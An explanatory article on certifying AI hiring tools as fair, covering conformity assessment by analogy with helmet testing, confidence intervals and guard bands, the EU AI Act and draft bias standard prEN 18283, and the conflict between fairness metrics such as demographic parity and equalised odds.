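# Certifying the fairness of AI systems: statistical tests, thresholds, documentation and monitoring

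## What does it mean to certify that an AI system is fair?

Conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a product meets stated requirements. Either the maker or an outside body can carry it out. Toys, lifts and medical devices go through it before they reach the European market. Lawmakers and standards bodies are now extending it to software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan. One requirement is fairness, meaning that the software should not treat women worse than men, or one ethnic group worse than another. The European Union wrote this approach into its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which classifies recruitment as a "high-risk" use of AI. The Act sets no numerical limit on unequal treatment, and the European standard on bias is still a draft. Before anyone can certify a system as fair, somebody has to decide what to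 measure, how large a difference between groups to allow, and how certain the result must be.

### How a bicycle helmet gets its certificate

*Conformity Assessment*, in a lexicon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces the international definition of conformity assessment, which covers any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection or certification. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not met.

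For example, certifying a bicycle helmet involves a requirement, a test method and a pass mark. In the United States, a federal rule requires helmets to protect riders' heads in a fall, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* sets out the test method. The manufacturer takes at least eight helmets of each size. For 4 to 24 hours, two stay at room temperature, two in the cold, two at about 50 °C and two under water. A technician then fastens each helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it on an anvil. On the flat anvil, it has to land at about 6.2 metres per second, which takes a fall of about two metres. The pass mark is a peak of 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity, and the helmet fails if any sample exceeds it under any of the conditions.

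Each American helmet carries a label certifying that it complies, and the manufacturer keeps the test records for at least three years and can provide them within 48 hours of a request. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, lists the terms European law uses for such labels and records. The manufacturer compiles technical documentation, a file of evidence on the product's design, manufacture and operation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which indicates conformity but does not prove it. For some products, a "notified body", an outside assessor designated by a public authority, must take part. Accell Bike Parts' *EU Declaration of Conformity in accordance with Regulation (EU) 2016/425* (2020) is a typical example. It lists one helmet's article number, the regulation and technical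 standard the helmet meets, and the notified body that examined the helmet type.

Checks continue after sale. In March 2026 the importer ProRider recalled about 9,546 helmets that did not meet the American rules on impact, stability, labelling and certification, according to CPSC's *ProRider Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026). Nobody had reported an injury. The last of the helmets had gone on sale almost three years earlier, so a non-conforming product can go unrecalled for years even when certification is required.

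The European pass mark for bicycle helmets is 250 g at an impact speed of 5.42 metres per second, according to the helmet maker Sweet Protection's *CE EN 1078 Bicycle Helmets*. The American standard sets a different limit and a different speed for the same object and the same kind of injury. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's handbook on such pass-or-fail decisions, leaves the choice of limits out of its scope as "business or policy decisions". Its mathematics applies only after someone has chosen the limits. Someone will likewise have to choose a limit on unfairness, because statisticians can work out what follows from the limit but cannot derive it.

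### Certifying an organisation, certifying a system

Many certificates that companies display cover the company rather than its products. The best known is ISO 9001, for quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), states that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not for its products. A helmet factory with this certificate has procedures for specifying, checking and correcting its output, but one of its helmets can still record 320 g in an impact test.

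The counterpart for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It has thirty-eight controls and requires a risk assessment, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes certification to it as voluntary and typically valid for three years, with an annual audit. Law, contract or context determines which risks are unacceptable, not the standard itself. A certificate therefore shows that auditors have checked the organisation's written procedures for handling such risks. It does not show whether a given product of that organisation is fair, or even legal, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The same limit appears in the rules for certifiers, which are listed in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation board. Certifiers must state on every certificate that it does not authorise the labelling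 of products, and their mark may not appear on a product or its packaging.

An employer who sees this certificate on a software vendor's website therefore learns that the vendor has a procedure for finding and treating risks such as bias, but not how many women its software rejects.

Still, there is a good case for looking at the organisation too, and it is stronger for AI than for helmets. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) argues that AI needs its own approach to certification because reviewers can read conventional software line by line, whereas an AI system learns its decision rules from data, often in a form that is hard to inspect, and retraining can change its behaviour. A test describes the system only on the day it is run, and it depends on the organisation whether anyone tests again after retraining. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026)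 accordingly proposes two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product, and ISO (2025) allows for this combination in its standard for bodies that certify AI management systems.

The product half is the less developed of the two. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act is concerned with risks to individuals. It called for standards that focus on systems and products, with testing against suitable metrics and thresholds. Some tools for examining a single system exist, such as the assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the catalogue as a detailed questionnaire that assessors use to go through a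 system's properties step by step. The verdict then depends on an argument built from the answers rather than on a measurement, such as the accelerometer reading used to test a helmet.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and sorts each one into "invite" or "reject". Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and an employer who uses the tool is the deployer. Discrimination law forbids unfavourable treatment because of sex, which makes women and men protected groups.

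An assessor runs the tool on applications from 400 women and 400 men, and the tool invites 120 of the women and 140 of the men. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 30% for women and 35% for men. The gap between these rates is 5 percentage points. The tolerance is the largest gap a certified tool may have. This example uses a tolerance of 10 points only to make the arithmetic easy.

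Some other measures of fairness take into account whether the rejected applicants were qualified, and a tool can do well on one measure and badly on another. Even once the measure is chosen, the comparison with a helmet is imperfect. The OIML guide's procedures apply to an item with a single measurable property that has, for practical purposes, one true value. A helmet dropped on a steel anvil comes close to that. But the gap between a CV-screening tool's selection rates for women and men depends on who applies. The same software could invite women and men equally often for nursing posts and at very different rates for engineering posts. So a requirement that the gap stay under 10 points means little unless it also specifies the applicants.

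### Chance, and two ways to be wrong

The assessor wants to know the true gap, the one that would emerge over all the applicants of the relevant kind. A sample of 800 gives only an estimate, and a different 800 would have given a somewhat different one. The usual yardstick for this wobble is the standard error, which for these data is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 400) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

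A confidence interval is a range of plausible values around the estimate. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap, here from about −1.5 to 11.5 points. The 95% is the confidence level, which describes the method more than the single result. If assessors drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true gap.

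This interval contains both zero and 10, so the data are compatible with a tool that treats women and men alike and with one that exceeds the tolerance. If the assessor had found the same selection rates among 4,000 women and 4,000 men, the interval would have run from about 3 to 7 points, which would have been enough to conclude that a gap exists and that it lies within the tolerance.

A hypothesis test uses the same arithmetic to reach a verdict. The assessor starts from a presumption and calculates how often chance would produce data at least this far out of line with it. If the answer is below a level set beforehand, commonly 5% (which corresponds to a 95% confidence level), the assessor rejects the presumption. If the tool had no gap, chance would produce a difference of 5 points or more, in either direction, about 13 times in 100, so an assessor who presumes no gap would keep that presumption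 and report no violation. If the true gap were exactly 10 points, chance would produce a measured gap of 5 points or less about 6 times in 100, so an assessor who presumes a gap of 10 points or more would keep that presumption too. With the same 800 applications, the tool therefore passes if the rules presume no gap, but not if they presume a gap of 10 points or more.

The assessor can make two errors: false certification (passing a tool whose true gap exceeds the tolerance) and false refusal (failing to pass a tool whose true gap is within it). OIML calls the probability of the first the consumer's risk and the probability of the second the producer's risk, after the party each error harms. With the CV-screening tool, however, a false certificate mainly harms the rejected applicants, who are not the provider's customers and have no say in the purchase.

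The tolerance is the largest true gap allowed. An assessor can trade one error against the other by setting the acceptance limit, the largest measured gap that passes, below the tolerance. Metrologists call the difference between these two limits a guard band. The table gives approximate chances of passing for two imaginary tools, each tested on 400 women and 400 men, with the tolerance still at 10 points.

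| True gap | Correct decision | Chance of passing if the measured gap may be up to 10 points | Chance of passing if it may be up to 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Pass | 93% | 44% |
| 12 points | Refuse | 27% | 1% |

With no guard band, a tool that exceeds the tolerance is certified more than one time in four. The strict limit nearly eliminates that error, but it rejects a tool with half the permitted gap more often than not. Moving the limit only shifts the risk of a wrong verdict between applicants and the provider. Testing on more applicants can reduce both risks but costs more, and the OIML guide treats weighing that cost against a more certain verdict as part of designing the assessment.

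### The 2021 proposal from Turin

Soon after the European Commission first proposed the AI Act, Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues (2021), researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and Italy's national metrology institute, tried to set out what a fairness certificate would require. In *Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence*, they observed that the proposal called for data governance but specified no metric for the quantity or suitability of the data. They grouped the missing pieces under data, algorithms and monitoring.

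For data, Tommasi and colleagues first ask for a list of aspects that every assessment must examine, with an exact definition of each protected characteristic, including whether it is categorical or continuous. This matters for age, for example, because comparing applicants over and under 50 can miss a disadvantage that begins at 58. They next ask for a list of hypothesis tests to run on each characteristic, with the ranges of confidence intervals "considered safe for certification". Finally, they ask for a list of methods for repairing training data so that the protected characteristic no longer influences the outcome. If the CV-screening tool learned from the past decisions of an employer that had favoured men, the repair would try to remove that pattern before training. They add that the size of the repair's effect indicates how much work is needed to bring the data to an acceptable level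 of fairness.

Their first request for algorithms is a declared bound on the gap. They write it, for equal selection rates, as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) < ε,

where Ŷ = 1 means that the system gives the favourable decision and A marks the group a person belongs to. The left side is the gap and ε is the tolerance, 10 points in the example above. They also want somebody to rank the competing fairness criteria or strike some out, because outside special cases no system can satisfy all of them at once. A further item is a limit on how much accuracy a provider may give up for fairness, with particular attention to accuracy for people outside the protected groups. The final one is a set of transparency rules on explaining how the system meets the fairness requirement.

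Tommasi and colleagues want monitoring to begin before the product exists. Most developers start from a pre-trained model, which has already learned from a large body of general data, and adapt it to their task. That model should pass its own fairness screening, they propose, to show how much it affects the finished system. Once the system is in use, they want a record of its behaviour over time, with periodic updates, because a measure adopted for fairness may affect people differently after some years. They also ask for stress tests of accuracy and fairness under "domain shift", where the data in use differ from the data in development. For example, the CV-screening tool might be used by an employer in another country, or in a trade where CVs look quite different.

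The proposal names these gaps but gives no value for ε, no confidence level, no sample size and no ceiling on lost accuracy, and it does not choose among the tests or the fairness criteria. It lists the hypothesis tests under data and the bound under algorithms, so the scheme does not set how confident an assessor must be that the system's gap is below ε. The two wrong decisions in the table above arise when the assessor makes that judgement.

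Later authors have found the numbers still missing. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the final law leaves many details of implementation open, and proposes that providers audit themselves at set intervals and publish the results on a central public platform, in return for a badge like the CE marking. Publication would let outsiders compare systems, though it would not tell them which result is good enough. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) starts from the position that the Act supplies no number and makes the provider declare and justify one. For robustness, meaning reliable performance under disturbance, its rule is

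required pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − permitted loss).

The provider supplies the claimed rate and the permitted loss. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one is available, a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with the law. Without this outside floor, the provider would set the pass mark for its own product. For bias, too, the paper requires the system to meet the declared number and the declared number to clear a floor.

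## What do the EU AI Act and its draft bias standard require?

The AI Act has no separate article on fairness. The duties relevant to it are mainly in Article 9, on risk management, and Article 10, on data. Both articles apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets a place at a school or university, and filtering job applications. The provider of the CV-screening tool therefore has to comply with both articles.

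### What the provider must examine and test

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

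The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The phrase could mean a limit on a rate, such as a gap of at most 10 percentage points between the rates for women and men, or a limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, such as the 5% level common in hypothesis tests. A fairness assessment needs both limits. The Act leaves the choice of both to the provider and requires only that the provider set them before testing.

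Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The provider must examine these data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Detecting some of these biases requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which a new Article 4a allows the provider to use under strict conditions. Article 10 places particular emphasis on cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a CV-screening tool rejects most older applicants, few of them will appear among the successful employees whose records train the next version.

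The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people the system is intended to be used on, and the place and setting of that use. A vendor that trained its tool on Danish CVs may therefore need more data before selling it in Portugal.

A system can be unfair for reasons other than its data. A provider might balance its training data carefully and still produce a tool that invites 20% of women and 40% of men, perhaps because the tool marks down career breaks. Article 9 would cover that gap as a risk to a fundamental right, and the provider would have to decide whether it was acceptable. Neither article names a measure of fairness or a maximum permitted gap.

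### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 provides for two procedures. In the first, "internal control" (Annex VI), the provider assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, including those of Articles 9 and 10. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

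In the second procedure, set out in Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and documentation. It can have full access to the training and test data if it needs them for the assessment, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

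Under Annex VII, someone other than the provider would check the gap between women and men, but very few of the uses in Annex III require this. The recitals of the amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, state that outside assessment of Annex III systems currently concerns only biometric ones, such as facial recognition. Even for these, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full can choose internal control. Tools for recruitment, credit and education go through internal control (Annex VI), without the outside examination that EU rules require for a bicycle helmet. The exception is a tool that is also part of a product with its own procedure under other EU law.

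The legislators explained in the original Act that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers had experience with product safety, and other AI systems posed different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other uses later. A provider that breaches its obligations by getting its own assessment wrong can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority first has to notice the breach, and it has no certificate from an independent assessor to start from.

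Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, counts self-assessment among the framework's main gaps. She points out that a provider can declare its own system not high-risk. The Act allows this for systems listed in Annex III that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only sorts CVs by date might qualify, but a tool that evaluates applicants would not, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The 2026 amendment still requires providers to register exempted systems in an EU database, but with less information.

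### Later deadlines, and a way around them

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the duties because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs.

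Under the same regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the duties begin may keep selling further units without certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor could therefore release a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and still sell it to new employers in 2030 without ever testing it for bias under the Act.

It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. The amending regulation refers to changes to a system's design, and its recital on the subject does not mention retraining. Yet retraining on new data can alter the selection rates for women and men even when the code stays the same. If retraining does not count, a provider could keep retraining an uncertified tool for years.

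### How a standard gets its legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described how these standards are produced in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, handle the standards for the AI Act. They are private bodies whose members are the national standards institutes. Their experts write a draft, outsiders can comment on it during a public enquiry, and the organisations deliver a final text. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

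Once the standard has that reference, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard remains voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that it meets the Act. But following it is safer, because an authority that disagrees has to overcome the presumption. A draft, or a finished standard without such a reference, does not create this presumption.

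The presumption applies only to the AI Act. A woman who sues an employer for sex discrimination relies on equality law, and a court may rule in her favour even if the provider of the employer's screening tool complied fully with the standards.

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered using the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management under the Act, but decided against it because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their definition of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system.

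JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the standard in July 2026, the first in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on 14 October through a reference in the Official Journal. The standard sets requirements for the organisation that provides AI systems, in line with Article 17. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the vendor's procedures, not how the vendor's tool treats women and men.

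The standards that deal more directly with the tool are still drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN". One of these, prEN 18228, covers risk management under Article 9. According to ELOT's *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the Greek standards body, the draft requires providers to set their own objective criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

CEN and CENELEC opened a separate draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, for public comment in October 2026. CEN submitted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) for comment in October 2025, and the resulting standard, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal about a year later. At that pace, the bias standard would gain legal effect in October 2027, about two months before the duties for recruitment tools begin. Providers would have little time to run the tests it requires, let alone repair a tool that failed them.

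### The draft standard on bias

The German standards institute, DIN, summarises the draft's scope in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias that results from algorithmic factors such as design choices, so it goes beyond the data sets that Article 10 deals with. The scope also includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. That phrase omits the people the system judges, but the summary adds that the scope applies in the context of the AI Act, which protects their rights.

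In Napolitano's paraphrase of the requirements, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article prohibits discrimination on any ground and gives a long list of examples. Besides sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, race and ethnic origin, the list includes religion, political opinion, language, wealth, social background and genetic features. For a CV-screening tool, sex, age and ethnic origin are obvious candidates. Language is another, since a tool might mark down the phrasing of people who write in their second language.

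For each risk, the provider then chooses a measure of bias and justifies the choice. The drafters acknowledge that no system can do well on all measures at once. The choice of measure can determine whether a system is judged biased, as an example from Napolitano shows. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that recommends 40 qualified people from the first group and 16 from the second has found 80% of the qualified applicants in both, so there is no gap on that measure. But the selection rates are 40% and 16%, a gap of 24 percentage points. As Napolitano describes the draft, a provider could choose either measure if it gave a good enough reason.

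Next, the provider sets its tolerances, which it must do before testing. This applies the rule in Article 9 to bias, and it prevents a provider from loosening a tolerance after a failed test. For example, the tool that invited 30% of 400 women and 35% of 400 men narrowly failed to show, at the 5% level, that its true gap was under 10 points. If the provider could raise the tolerance to 11 points after seeing that result, the tool would pass, because a true gap of 11 points would produce a measured gap of 5 points or less by chance only three or four times in 100.

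The draft also places the burden of proof on the provider, which has to show that its system is acceptable, as in an equivalence test. If there are too few data to tell, the system does not pass. The draft thus ties the test to the tolerance, which the 2021 proposal from Turin did not do. This favours the people whom the system is used to judge, because a provider can no longer benefit from testing on a small sample.

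However, that protection depends on how strict the tolerance is. Suppose a tool invites 17% of 400 women and 35% of 400 men to interview, so women are about half as likely to be invited. If the provider had set a tolerance of 25 percentage points, the tool would pass even this stricter kind of test, because a measured gap of 18 points or less would occur by chance only about once in 100 times if the true gap were 25. The provider would still have to justify the tolerance in writing, and an authority may find the justification unconvincing. Napolitano mentions neither a minimum confidence level nor any outside limit on the tolerance, such as the floor that *Governance-as-Code* proposed.

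The draft standard requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For the CV-screening tool, the data are the past applications it learned from, and the output is the "invite" or "reject" label it gives each new one. The outcomes are the interviews and jobs that people get. Outcomes can differ from the output because recruiters may trust the tool's rejections of women more readily than its rejections of men, or may ignore the tool. One practical argument for the weaker rule on outcomes is that there are none to measure before the sale, and afterwards the employer holds most of the information. Article 72 of the Act separately requires the provider to monitor its system in use. Still, a provider could meet the draft's mandatory testing requirements without knowing whether its tool had changed who gets hired.

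All of these choices and results go into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act requires. An authority can read the profile, but the public has no right to see it, so applicants will not know which measure the provider chose, how large a gap it considered acceptable or what biases it found.

Napolitano illustrates the drawback of this with Facebook's job advertisements. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women only 6% of the time. The advertisers had not asked for either skew. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded in 2025 that the algorithm discriminated. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that the algorithm merely reaches the people most likely to be interested,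 much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. A provider could use the same argument in a bias profile to justify its measure. Outsiders could collect the evidence on Facebook themselves and dispute the argument, but few people outside an employer's personnel department can do the same for a CV-screening tool.

The Commission still has to decide whether the finished standard should have legal effect. It told the Ombudsman that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A bias standard can meet the condition on tests fairly easily, since two assessors using the same data, measure and tolerance will reach the same verdict. The condition on clarity is harder to meet when the provider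 chooses the measure and the tolerance. Much will depend on how strictly the final text regulates the provider's justification for those choices.

### Should standards bodies decide such questions?

Equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination, noticed the problem early. *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from their European network, Equinet, has a chapter titled "Will standards decide when AI is too biased or discriminatory?" Harmonised standards had until then dealt mainly with product safety. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in written answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

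Critics first object that the question is not technical. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, describes a dilemma that other commentators had already described. CEN and CENELEC can settle the open moral questions themselves, though they arguably lack the authority to do so, or they can seek a consensus among parties with conflicting interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

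The draft avoids both by leaving the hardest choices to the provider. The committee therefore does not have to say how much worse a tool may treat women. But the provider has less right to decide this than the committee, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

The Commission's defence is that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical knowledge, much of it in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for having engineers write the test procedures, but a much weaker one for having them set the tolerance, because knowing about software doesn't particularly qualify someone to do that. The Commission also points to its own supervision. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to give a standard legal effect. The European Parliament and member states can still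 object after a standard has that effect. If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

The Commission checks whether a standard fits the law, and says it may not interfere with the technical content beyond that. This check is very useful where the Act contains a clear requirement, but less so for bias, because the Act sets no limit on unequal treatment. Officials therefore have no number to compare the standard against, or the tolerance that a provider sets under it.

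The two sides also disagree about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts may have classified the same people differently. For instance, a freelance consultant could be counted as a consultancy in one and as an independent expert in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations and the Commission holds no official statistics.

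Civil society is involved in the work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group within JTC 21 on inclusiveness, and Equinet and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit take part in the drafting. The consumer organisation ANEC, which receives on average €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its work on standards, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. However, the Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

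Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns about secrecy to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted access to the minutes and working documents, and disclosure of the experts' affiliations, including the clients of those who were consultants. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

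The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It argued that the judgments do not apply until then, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading of the judgments is plausible, but it means the public gains a right to see the rules only after the experts have made the important choices. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, because anyone can comment on a draft such as prEN 18283, but commenters do not learn which options the committee rejected or who argued against them.

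Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful. But she stressed that transparency is important wherever a measure will play a key role in applying EU law, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman made the request public in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

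Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which cannot simply order two private organisations to publish their minutes. But the law governing its relations with them may soon change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one.

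## Which measure of fairness should be tested, and for which groups?

Most of the measures a provider could choose under the draft bias standard compare a single rate between two groups. The measures differ in which people the rate covers.

### Five measures applied to one tool

Suppose the two groups in Napolitano's example, with 50 and 20 qualified applicants, are 100 men and 100 women who apply for engineering jobs through the CV-screening tool, and the employer's records show who is qualified. The tool again invites 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex, but now also invites 10% of the unqualified ones.

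| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and invited | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and invited | 5 | 8 |
| Invited in total | 45 | 24 |

A woman who saw the totals might complain that men get almost twice as many interviews. Demographic parity addresses this complaint by requiring equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1),

where Ŷ = 1 means that the tool invites the applicant, and A is 0 for women and 1 for men. Here the gap is 21 percentage points. The impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.53, far below the 0.8 of the American "four-fifths rule".

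Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a tool can satisfy it by inviting qualified men and the same percentage of women picked almost at random, which can easily happen if the training data contain few women. Second, it rules out a perfect tool, because one that invited exactly the qualified applicants would invite 50 men and 20 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.40, even lower than 0.53.

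They proposed equal opportunity instead, which compares only qualified applicants:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

where Y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified. The complaint behind it is that a qualified woman has a worse chance than a qualified man. In the example both have an 80% chance, so the gap is zero.

Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds the matching condition for unqualified applicants:

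Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, where Ŷ is the predicted outcome, Y is the actual outcome and A is group membership.

This also covers the complaint that unqualified men slip through more easily than unqualified women. The tool passes again, with 10% for both.

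Predictive parity starts from the people the tool has invited and asks how many are qualified:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

Here the employer may complain, because an invitation should indicate the same chance that a candidate is qualified, whoever receives it. The tool fails this test because 89% of the invited men are qualified (40 of 45), but only 67% of the invited women are (16 of 24). Recruiters who notice this have a reason to take the tool's invitations to women less seriously.

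Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates among applicants who share some relevant characteristic R, such as the job they applied for:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, R = r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, R = r), for every value r.

Comparing men and women who applied for the same job addresses the complaint that the women do worse. It can also show that an overall gap has an innocent explanation. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. In the published figures for six departments, about half of the men but only 7% of the women had applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into. When statisticians compared men and women within each department, the apparent bias against women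 disappeared and a small bias in their favour remained.

### Why the measures conflict

The tool treats qualified men and women alike, and it also treats unqualified men and women alike. It still fails two of the measures because the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified, is 50% for men and 20% for women.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the problem in one equation. Let p be the base rate, FNR the share of qualified applicants that the tool rejects, FPR the share of unqualified applicants that it invites, and PPV the share of invited applicants who are qualified. Out of N applicants, the tool invites p(1 − FNR)N qualified people and (1 − p)FPR × N unqualified people. Among those invited, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

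FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the men this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for the women 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10.

Equalised odds requires FPR and FNR to be the same for both groups, and predictive parity requires the same of PPV. If both hold, p/(1 − p) must also be the same, which is impossible if the base rates differ. The only exception is a tool that never invites an unqualified applicant, because both sides of the equation are then zero.

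Suppose the provider wants 89% of the invited women to be qualified, as with the men, while still inviting 80% of the qualified women. The equation gives an FPR of 0.025, so the tool may invite only two unqualified women instead of eight. It then satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, which *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms is possible with unequal base rates. But an unqualified man is now four times as likely to be invited as an unqualified woman, and the women's selection rate has fallen from 24% to 18%.

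Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR), which here is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool is no more likely to invite a qualified person than an unqualified one. To close the gap by inviting 21 more women, the tool would have to invite at least 17 unqualified women, because only four qualified women remain uninvited.

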